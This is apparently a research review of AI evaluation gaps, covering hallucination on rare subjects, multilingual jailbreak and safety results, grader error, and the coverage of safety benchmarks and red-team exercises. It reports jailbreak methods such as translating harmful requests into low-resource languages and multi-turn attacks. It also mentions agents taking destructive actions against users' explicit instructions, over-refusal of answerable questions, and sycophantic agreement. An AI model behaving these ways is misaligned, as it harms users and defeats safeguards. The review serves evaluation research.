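Whether this uncertainty helps the user depends on the kind of answer. In the long answers that Braslavski and colleagues collected, GPT-5 averaged 30 checkable claims about a head river and 27 about a tail river. The precision scores above imply that about 8 of the 30 were unsupported, compared with about 14 of the 27. Someone asking about the River Yare would get nearly as much detail as someone asking about the Yangtze, but much less of it would be supported.

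Models decline to answer more readily when the question is short, but they do so unevenly. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) used 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. Models tended to abstain when the item was invented and to guess when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that a real item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile. If they are right, a test that uses made-up names to check whether a model admits ignorance will overstate how well the model handles rare things that exist.

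Training also matters, and developers differ widely. Li took the questions in the three hardest tiers that models did not answer correctly and calculated how often they gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. The rate was 98% for GPT-4.1, 3% to 4% for the smaller GPT-5 models, and 11% on average for Claude models, with a range of 3% to 28%.

Those differences affect how to interpret the sixth-tier scores, because Li gives no credit for either a refusal or a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.7 missed roughly 80% of the available credit. If it falls within the range for Claude models, it answered between 2% and 22% of the questions wrongly and declined most of the others. GPT-5.5 clearly gave more correct answers, but we can't tell from the scores which model gave more wrong ones.

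For someone with a rare disease, a refusal is safer than an invented treatment, but it still leaves the question unanswered. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall score was 21.5 points lower. Li suspects that the newer model could have correctly answered many of the questions it declined, which is plausible but hard to prove. Counting refusals as correct answers would hide this problem, while counting them as false answers would exaggerate the danger.

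### When models can search the web

Most of these results come from models answering from memory, but many assistants can now look things up. Older experiments suggest that this could remove the decline on rare entities or even reverse it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy was highest on the rarest facts. When a keyword search chose the paragraphs, the models no longer did badly on rare facts, although the search was slightly less likely to find the right passage for these. In the PopQA experiments, search helped most with unpopular entities and sometimes hurt large models on popular ones, because the retrieved text misled them about things they already knew.

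In both studies, the search covered Wikipedia and the questions were mostly about things Wikipedia describes. Live searches also involve subjects that hardly anyone has written about, and can return pages about a more famous namesake. They may also favour popular pages. The slight disadvantage that Kandpal and colleagues measured is evidence of such a bias in one simple search method, but only weak evidence about the search engines that assistants use today.

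In tests published in 2026, web search greatly reduced hallucinations but left many. Fan and colleagues tested models in conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, which they chose because these fields often involve rare information and mistakes in them have serious consequences. Outside programming, they required a citation for each factual claim and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source was wrong or did not support it. In programming, they counted responses that used non-existent packages or functions. Averaged over the four fields, web search cut the hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode.

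Search helped unevenly. On medical guidelines, Opus 4.5's error rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2%, but on legal questions GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. These rates count a true claim as an error if its citation is wrong, so the standard is stricter than truth alone. Search mainly reduced citations of the wrong source. On research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of such errors fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share of claims that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found.

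Models with search do much better on short questions with a single answer, which suit a search engine. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with thinking and web search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, even though its questions are often obscure.

Neither result shows how much search helps on rare subjects. Fan and colleagues based half of their research questions on papers with 5 to 30 citations and half on papers with more than 1,000, but their main results combine the two. Until evaluators break down results with search by popularity, the decline seen when models answer from memory is a poor basis for estimating how often an assistant with search will fail on rare subjects.

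## Do safety results in English hold in other languages?

A model that behaves safely in English usually behaves somewhat less safely in other languages. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the language and the kind of request, and a few tests find that models behave less safely in English. Researchers have tested other languages far less than English, and the most quoted figure, for GPT-4 in 2023, is easy to misread. Graders also make more mistakes in some languages than in English, which can create an apparent gap or hide a real one.

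### How unevenly researchers test languages

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers from 2020 to 2024 and recorded which languages each one studied. English appeared about ten times as often as Chinese, which has an enormous amount of text online, and the gap between English and other languages grew over the period. Of 24 reports developers published about their models, only five mentioned safety work in several languages. The review predates today's models, so it is better evidence of the field's practices up to 2024 than of what developers test now.

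A low-resource language has little text available for training and testing models. Some researchers call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Swahili makes up only 0.0095%, although it is one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa. A language can therefore be rare in training text even when many of a model's potential users speak it.

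Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited the safety datasets available in Hausa, Swahili and French, which they chose to represent low-, middle- and high-resource languages. They found 20. Because a multilingual dataset can be thorough in one language and thin in another, they assessed each language within a dataset separately, which gave seven entries for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French.

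Those counts overstate how much data is available in Swahili and Hausa. Four of the Swahili entries reuse the same pool of tweets with different labels. One Hausa dataset's public repository is advertised as containing 17,150 labelled tweets but contains none of them. The paper on another Hausa dataset describes 986 items, but only 300 have been released.

The table shows the best material the audit found for each kind of harm. Native material is text written or collected in the language itself. Adapted material is a translation that native speakers have adjusted to their own culture.

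| Kind of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native |
| Misinformation | Translated or machine-written | Native | Translated |

No dataset covers self-harm in Hausa, even in translation. Onuoha and colleagues would fill the gaps on self-harm and sexual content first, because people often raise these subjects through idiom and euphemism, which a translated English prompt would miss. Coverage depends on more than the amount of text in a language. Swahili has native data on misinformation while French has none, because researchers collected Swahili tweets about an election.

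Translation quality can also vary within one dataset, which a count of its languages doesn't show. UbuntuGuard, a safety test in ten African languages, used the same process for Hausa and Swahili and set a minimum score of 70 on an automatic measure of translation quality. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4, but UbuntuGuard released both. The Hausa conversations scored 93.3, so the process failed on one type of text, not on Hausa in general.

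The audit is limited because only one person rated each entry, and sorting the datasets' many labels into six kinds of harm took judgement. It also covers only languages that already had several datasets. Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers, apparently had no dedicated safety test until Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) wrote *AlbanianLLMSafety*, a set of 2,951 short prompts in 11 categories. They wrote the prompts in Albanian instead of translating them. However, they used only the standard language, leaving out dialects and slang that people might use to express some of these harms. They have not published results for any models.

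### The 79% figure for GPT-4

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests in English and twelve other languages, with people judging the answers. Later papers often cite the result as a 79% failure rate in low-resource languages. That figure pools four languages and counts an attack as successful if GPT-4 complied with the request in any of them.

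| Language | GPT-4 went along with the request | Answer was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 29.8% |
| At least one of the four low-resource languages | 79.0% | |

The average for the four languages is 35%. The pooled figure is useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker, who can try all four languages and needs only one to work. It does not show how often the safeguards fail in a single language such as Zulu, and comparing it with the English rate sets four attempts against one. The researchers estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages. Most of them are not attackers, so the rate for their own language is more relevant to them than the pooled figure.

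Even the single-language rates were much lower in languages with more text, ranging from 0.6% in Italian to 13.3% in Bengali. The rates for Hmong and Guarani might have been higher if GPT-4 had understood those languages better, since about two thirds of its answers were nonsensical or unclear.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 79% figure without mentioning the pooling. This systematic review of 50 papers, selected from about 1,500, concludes that models are more vulnerable in low-resource languages. It adds that translated English tests represent local harms poorly, and that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions. Many of the attack rates it quotes are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the review is better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its present size.

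### More recent tests

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are newer than GPT-4 but no longer current. They gave each model 47 harmful requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, and judged the answers by hand. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to 17.4% of the requests in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. No other model exceeded 10% in any language.

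English had the lowest rate for every model, but the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.089). A test with 47 requests could easily miss a modest gap, so this result is weak evidence that language makes no difference, but better evidence that a simple request in a low-resource language no longer gets past most models.

The results were very different in longer conversations. On average, the models gave harmful answers in 72.7% of the English conversations, 69.4% of the Afrikaans, 62.3% of the Swahili, 49.1% of the Zulu and 45.7% of the Xhosa. The models also gave more irrelevant or meaningless answers in Zulu and Xhosa, so the lower rates in those languages may be due more to the models' poor comprehension than to good safeguards.

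In these long conversations, most models had English rates at least as high as their Swahili rates. The weakness therefore lies in long conversations generally, and these results give no reason to think it is worse in Swahili. Onuoha and colleagues nonetheless cite the high Swahili rates as a sign that developers fixed the weakness that was easy to test and left this one open in low-resource languages.

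Marx and Dunaiski also had native speakers conduct the conversations, and the rates rose by 20 points in Afrikaans, about 12 in both Xhosa and Zulu, and 1 in Swahili. They conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. But the rate also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so much of the increase probably came from having a person respond to what the model said. The native speakers also worked with only three of the seven models.

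A much smaller test found a clear gap on single requests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 75 HarmBench requests. None of the English answers was unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Those 375 answers came from the same 75 requests in five languages, so they provide less independent evidence than answers to 375 different requests would. Finding no unsafe answers to 75 English requests is also compatible with a true failure rate of several percent.

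Gaikwad compares the 9.3% with the 79% for GPT-4 and suggests that safety training has improved. However, the 9.3% is an average over languages, while the 79% is a pooled figure. In the two languages both studies tested, the rates are similar. GPT-4's rate was 13.3% in Bengali and 6.5% in Hindi, and Llama's was 10.7% in Bengali and 9.3% in Hindi. The models and requests differ, so these figures are weak evidence of either improvement or decline.

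The gap is far larger in one test from the audit by Onuoha and colleagues, where about 90% of harmful requests were refused in English and 40% in Hausa. That test has only 14 requests per language, all written by a single author, and no native speaker independently reviewed the Hausa ones.

The best comparison across many languages is a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Swahili. The requests involved privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

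Models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, though all results stayed within about 10–15% of the English ones. A fall from 90% acceptable answers to 80%, for example, would double the failures. Results were also worse in Japanese and Mandarin, even though both languages have plenty of text. On attempts to override instructions, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili.

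English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the share of acceptable answers in English was about 8 percentage points lower than in the best other language for one model and 14 points lower for the other. Acceptable answers were about as common in Cantonese as in English, though the institutes had only part of the test in Cantonese. Answers also had to be relevant to count as acceptable, so some of the overall gap between languages may come from answers that were irrelevant but not dangerous.

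For the main results, the institutes ran the tests once in each language, with few reviewers, in early 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three joint exercises by their network, the most recent in July 2025. This evidence therefore comes from models now well behind the frontier.

### Language and local setting

Most of these tests use requests translated from English, so they measure the effect of changing the language but not of also replacing the people, places and laws with local ones.

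Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of language and setting in *ROK-FORTRESS*, a test of security and public-safety risks built by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Of its 1,235 tasks, 670 refer to particular institutions, people or places. Each of these has four versions, which combine English or Korean text with American or Korean references, so researchers can vary the language or the setting while keeping the other fixed. The other 565 tasks contain no local references, so they need only an English and a Korean version.

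Graders scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, giving more weight to more dangerous information. Averaged over 14 models, switching the language to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. On the tasks without local references, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean. The researchers had expected Korean references to get past safeguards designed around Western ones, which would have raised the scores.

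The models may only appear safer in Korean because translation weakened the test's requests, which had been refined against American models to get past their safeguards. Lee and colleagues therefore rewrote every task as a plain request of one or two sentences and measured how often the models complied. The average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 percentage points. Five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied more often in Korean, by 6 points.

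Testing those open models only with the elaborate requests would suggest that Korean was the safer language, while testing them only with plain requests would suggest the opposite. The closed models' lower rates may partly reflect general caution, since models also refused more of the harmless requests in Korean, in some cases about twice as many. But caution does not fully explain the difference. Among the harmful requests they answered, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful answers in Korean, perhaps because they had less detail to offer.

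*ROK-FORTRESS* creates its Korean setting by replacing American names with Korean equivalents, so the underlying threats stay the same. Lee and colleagues mention two other Korean tests in which local content made models fail more often. They attribute the different result in one of these, which also used images, partly to new harmful requests about Korean subjects, such as sensitive historical topics. If so, swapping names is a cautious way to isolate the effect of setting, but it is poorly suited to finding local harms.

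Two further examples show why new local requests matter. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which an open model, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A translated American test is unlikely to ask about those products. In the institutes' exercise, Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request was supposed to involve copyright infringement of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped with the request would have done nothing wrong there.

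### How much of the gap is grader error?

If a grader makes more mistakes in one language than in another, the results can show a difference that does not exist. The institutes checked their automatic grader against people and found that it disagreed with them on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in English, Malay, Swahili and Cantonese. Grading can evidently be poor even in languages with a lot of text, such as Japanese and Mandarin.

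The grader and people disagreed most often about answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. The grader often accepted such answers when people rejected them. Automatic scoring would therefore have missed real failures in Japanese and could have hidden part of the gap. Vij and colleagues avoided this by using the human judgements for their main results.

A grader chosen for its performance in English can also be less accurate in other languages. Lee and colleagues compared groups of three grading models with human judgements. The group that matched best on the original English tasks had an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses, and is 1 at best) of 0.88 on those tasks and 0.75 on the fully Korean version. They used a different group that did about equally well on all the versions. People then rechecked five models' answers to a sample of tasks. All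 five still had lower harm scores in Korean, although the difference was statistically significant for only two.

Grader error is a more serious problem for the Chinese results from the dataset of rivers, disasters and cars. Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 about these entities in English and Chinese and compared the answers' factual precision (the share of claims that the evidence supported). The first and third rows below use only the entity's Wikipedia page as evidence, and the others add pages from a Wikipedia search.

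| GPT-5's factual precision | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, own page | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| English, with search results | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Chinese, own page | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chinese, with search results | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The Chinese scores are 17 to 26 points lower than the English scores when the entity's own page is used as evidence. To check the Chinese grader, the researchers took English claims that people had already judged and translated them and their supporting pages into Chinese. The grader marked 53.9% of the claims as supported, compared with 61.7% for the human judges. Adding those 7.8 points to the Chinese scores would still leave a gap of about 9 to 18 points.

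That correction is probably too small. The grader had translated English pages in the check, but in the experiment it had to rely on Chinese Wikipedia, which often has less information on these subjects. Adding search results as evidence lowered the Chinese scores by 12 to 22 points, apparently because the search brought up misleading passages. Since extra evidence cannot make a true claim false, this drop indicates a larger error in the grading.

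The scores for the best-known disasters are suspicious too. In English, GPT-5 scored well above the small Llama model on these, but in Chinese it scored 0.45 and Llama 0.48. It is hard to believe that GPT-5 knows no more than Llama when asked in Chinese. Different models also graded the English and Chinese answers, and the Chinese test covered only the 1,838 of the 3,000 entities with a Chinese Wikipedia page. GPT-5 may well be less accurate in Chinese, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

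Gaikwad's result is also vulnerable to this objection. A small automatic classifier labelled the answers, and no native speaker checked them. The highest Yoruba rate, 24% on one group of requests, is based on six answers.

The gaps based on direct human judgement are more reliable, including the large one for GPT-4 in 2023 and the smaller one in the institutes' exercise, although both concern old models. The finding that open models comply more often with plain requests in Korean depends on an automatic classifier, but it only had to recognise refusals, which is easier than judging how harmful an answer is.

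*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. For each of thousands of statements of opinion, the researchers wrote two replies, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or refusing. They then calculated which reply each model gave a higher probability, so the study needed no grader. Two people fluent in each language checked samples of the translations.

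Every model preferred the agreeing reply more often in five languages that are almost absent from instruction-training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in languages with plenty of text. The increase ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model made for Indian languages. The gap was no smaller on dangerous subjects. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on topics such as illegal activities and drug use.

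Training on a language seems to help. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3 had almost no gap in languages with a moderate or small amount of text, such as Hindi and Tamil. But the method measures a preference between two fixed replies, not what a model would write for a user. A model that barely understands Lao might favour the agreeing reply for a superficial reason, such as its repeating more of the user's words. Shah and colleagues can rule out grader error as the cause of their gap, but they cannot fully separate a willingness to endorse harmful views from a failure to understand them.

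## Which risks and situations do safety tests leave out?

Judging which risks and situations a test covers is harder than recording which languages it contains, because nobody has a complete list of risks or situations. Researchers may use "coverage" to mean the categories of risk a test includes, the range of meaning its prompts span, or the situations of use it represents. For example, a test with a hundred questions about poisons covers that category of risk. But if every question is a version of "How do I make this?", the prompts span a narrow range of meaning, and if none comes from a parent whose child has just swallowed something, the test misses an obvious situation.

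Public tests have large gaps on all three measures. It is less clear how much of this is due to neglect, because one demanding test can reveal more than thousands of easy questions, and developers do not publish all their tests.

### Categories of risk

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and an accompanying Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The Code names four large-scale risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It also lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as finding security holes in software) and nine propensities (things a model tends to do, such as making up facts).

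Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how well six public benchmarks, with 194,955 questions in total, match this list. Five appear in major developers' published documents, and the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the experts best out of three models, then labelled the full set. Its agreement score was 0.75 out of 1 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The Code does not map capabilities and propensities to the four risks, so the researchers made their own mapping and added up the labels.

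| Risk | Labels | Labels as a share of all questions | Main sources of the labels | Questions on the dangerous ability itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Making up facts (104,640), bias (56,249) | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Using abilities harmfully (1,857), lawlessness (1,353) | 17 on CBRN threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) | 31 on cyberattacks |
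| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88.2% does not show that these benchmarks test manipulation thoroughly, because the researchers treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a made-up fact, and made-up facts as a component of manipulation. An MMLU question about anatomy can therefore count as a test of manipulation. The researchers also seem to have counted much more of MMLU than developers use to score models. They report 115,700 questions, but the test has 15,908. The rest are probably practice material distributed with it.

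The small figures are probably too high. The 1,353 lawlessness labels count towards both cyber offence and CBRN, and most of the misalignment questions come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. Nearly all the labels for using abilities harmfully come from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini gave that label to 1,852 of the exam's questions and gave the label for made-up facts to exactly the same number, which suggests it labelled most of the exam in bulk.

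However, much of the gap comes from the choice of benchmarks. MMLU and CommonsenseQA test knowledge and reasoning, so nobody should expect them to cover cyberattacks. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 398 prompts from HarmBench, a safety test, and found 67 about cybercrime and 56 about chemical or biological harm. That is more on each subject than all six other benchmarks contain. Prandi and colleagues also note that OpenAI and Anthropic report results on SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation, but did not include it themselves.

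The audit's evidence supports its main conclusion, that the benchmarks developers cite most often are not enough on their own to show compliance with the Code, but it does not show that hardly anyone tests for weapons or cyberattacks.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) counted benchmarks instead of questions and included only those about safety, which they defined broadly to include fairness and privacy. They searched conference papers and preprints by keyword, checked the abstracts by hand and coded the benchmarks in batches. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks and stopped at 210. A second researcher checked each benchmark's coding.

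They sorted the benchmarks by whether safety testers are aware of the risk and whether researchers understand it:

- 170 test for known, well-understood risks with triggers set in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards).
- 33 explore risks that people anticipate but do not fully understand, for example by using software that keeps altering prompts until it finds a new jailbreak.
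- 5 cover problems that other researchers have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, such as how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.
- 2 look for failures that nobody had foreseen. One used tests written by a language model, and the other let several models interact and watched for behaviour such as herding.

Despite this, 170 of the benchmarks may be well designed, because a fixed set of prompts is good for checking whether a known weakness has returned. It is poor for finding new weaknesses, and problems arise when developers treat a good score on known risks as evidence about all risks. Stating which risks a benchmark leaves out could help prevent this and takes almost no effort, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks do so.

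Only 36 of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between degrees of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The others would count a crude insult and usable instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Most benchmarks also ignore how common each kind of request is, and Yu and colleagues propose weighting to correct this. They describe their exact counts as indicative. They coded benchmarks until no new patterns appeared, which is a sensible way to find the range of practices but does not guarantee representative percentages.

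Good results in one category of risk may be a poor guide to results in another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) mapped 40 benchmarks for agents (systems that act through tools such as email and code) onto ten categories of risk. They found broad coverage but warn that benchmark counts often overstate its depth. They also ran twelve models on four benchmarks covering harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in data, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. The four rankings of the models showed no sign of agreement, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Differences in how the benchmarks are scored may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a developer cannot assume that a model that refuses harmful requests will also ignore hidden instructions.

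### The range of meaning

Two tests can use the same category names for very different prompts. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the prompts in five public safety datasets by meaning rather than by category name. They used a model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for prompts with similar meanings. They then reduced each list to a point on a flat map and used an algorithm to group nearby points.

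The prompts fell into six groups, with subjects such as hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. The datasets were spread unevenly across these groups. GretelAI's prompts were concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm, so a model tested on only one of them would be tested much less on the other's main subject.

The groups are only moderately distinct, scoring about 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean clearer separation. One method for choosing the number of groups pointed to five, but the researchers chose six, partly because they expected more groups. GPT-4 named each group based on four of its prompts.

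Prompt length could also have affected the map. The median prompt was over 700 characters in both GretelAI and WildGuardMix, but between 55 and 136 characters in the other three datasets. GretelAI and WildGuardMix also had the most distinctive subjects, so some of their distance from the other datasets may reflect style instead of subject.

More basically, this method can find a gap in one dataset only if another dataset fills it. If all five lack prompts about a certain harm, the map does not show the gap. Finding such gaps requires an outside comparison, such as a record of real user prompts.

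Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts were about 3.1 times as similar to one another as to the real queries. In case this result depended on wording, Kaur repeated the comparison with a model that represents meaning and found a ratio of about 3.5 (0.19 against 0.055). The two benchmarks were also roughly as far from each other as from the real queries, so they do not reflect a single pattern of chatbot use.

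The ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because texts on any one subject resemble each other more than they resemble a mixture of texts on many subjects. Ordinary queries are also the wrong comparison for a test of deliberate misuse. Kaur considers building a large public collection of real attacks more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Without such a collection, nobody can tell how much of the range of real attacks AdvBench and HarmBench miss.

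Gaps in the meanings a test covers matter only if models behave differently on the prompts it leaves out. Stewart and colleagues found some evidence that they do in 81 models' results on HarmBench, which has 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If models differed only in a general tendency to refuse, one number per model should predict which prompts it passes. A statistical model that gave each AI model a separate number for each type of prompt predicted held-out results clearly better, with an error score of 0.258 compared with 0.322 for the best version with a single number.

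A model's good record on blunt requests therefore only imperfectly predicts how it will handle requests with more context. Some of the difference may come from the copyright prompts, where results can depend on what a model has memorised. Gaikwad dropped these prompts from a multilingual test because the model could reproduce English lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, and that difference in ability does not show whether the model would refuse.

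### Situations of use

Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks they examined, or 68%, use a single message and a single reply, so they miss dangers that emerge gradually. The researchers also built a trial benchmark about American teenagers' mental health that covers more situations. In some prompts the teenager states the problem directly, while in others they hint at it, present it as role play or reveal it over several messages.

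Many tests also assume that the danger comes from a user with bad intentions or from an outside attacker. In *DailySafe* (2026), a test that combines text and images, the user always wants something harmless, and the danger comes from facts that emerged earlier in the task. For example, a user might mention having cleaned a floor with bleach and later send a photo of a different cleaner, asking how much to use. The test includes safe versions, in which one earlier fact is different, to check that the model does not warn about everything. It also measures whether the model keeps helping with the task.

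Agents face situations that chatbots do not. Li and colleagues found that most agent benchmarks run in sandboxes (closed test environments) and focus on outside threats, neglecting failures that start within the agent. For example, an agent's working memory can fill up during an ordinary long session. The software then condenses the earlier conversation, and the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against the user's explicit instructions. A short test would miss this failure because it would end before the memory filled up.

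Some harms do not show up in any single conversation. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces red teaming back to military exercises in which a team imitated the enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. According to the paper, this adversarial approach often sidelines wider harms, such as reinforcing racial stereotypes or marginalising dialects. If a model gave speakers of one dialect slightly worse help each time, each answer might still pass on its own. To notice the difference, a tester would have to compare many answers across groups rather than search for an attack that works.

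### Who tests, and with what instructions

Red teams choose where to look. Bengio and colleagues say the risks an exercise covers depend on factors including who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. They warn that finding nothing does not mean the risk is low.

The most detailed evidence is about the instructions testers receive. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Some testers received little more than an instruction to make the AI behave badly, while others received hundreds of words on a single area of risk.

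To measure the effect, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises and had a model rewrite them for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy), each at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version used only the words "physical harm", the middle version specified loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making ricin, a poison. An AI attacker used the resulting 45 sets of instructions against five open models, and another model graded about 20,800 responses.

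Overall, the level of detail in the instructions made little difference. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the middle ones and 17.3% with the narrowest. But these averages combine opposite patterns. Across the five models, psychological-harm attacks worked best with the narrowest instructions, succeeding 22.7% of the time. Against GLM-5.2, the largest model tested, physical-harm attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broadest instructions but 5.3% when the instructions named ricin, apparently because mentioning ricin triggered refusals. Testing only ricin would therefore have made GLM-5.2 seem less vulnerable to physical-harm attacks than testing with broad instructions.

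The kind of harm affected the odds of a successful attack almost as much as the choice of model did. Switching to a different harm changed the odds by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for switching to a different model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision".

That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. It measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different harms the attacker found, and models may simply have weaker defences against some harms than others. The attacker was also an AI model, and people might depart from their instructions more freely. The argument about coverage depends mainly on the simpler point that a team asked to look for physical harm will report little about psychological harm, and that hardly needs an experiment.

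Recruiting a wider range of testers is one possible remedy. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public red-team exercises from 2024 and responds to the criticism that developers' teams lack diversity and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name.

The first exercise, part of a NIST pilot, was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They had only three scenarios: getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, getting a travel adviser to make mistakes, and getting a film guide to reveal spoilers. However varied the participants were, they had little chance to report dangers outside these areas. An exercise run with Singapore's government covered nine countries and their languages but concentrated on bias. Kennedy and colleagues do not compare the public's findings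 with those of an in-house team testing the same systems, so their case for public teams remains plausible but untested.

Gaikwad argues that the people who write a list of harms matter more than those who search it, because the list reflects its writers' backgrounds and tests built from it rarely reveal harms it omits. The argument also covers automated attackers, which now beat people at searching a given list but do not detect missing entries. A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that a test assumes. Gaikwad defines the "threat-model coverage gap" as the distance between the population a threat model is written for and the population the system serves.

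Two of Gaikwad's precedents come from medicine. From 1977 to 1993, American regulators kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so the data on doses and side effects came mostly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A later study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In both cases, the tests were sound for the people they included but didn't reveal the risks to people they left out.

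Developers can also learn of harms their tests missed after release, when users report them. Gaikwad accepts that this helps but points out that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. People whose problems never reach the English-language press are less likely to get them fixed.

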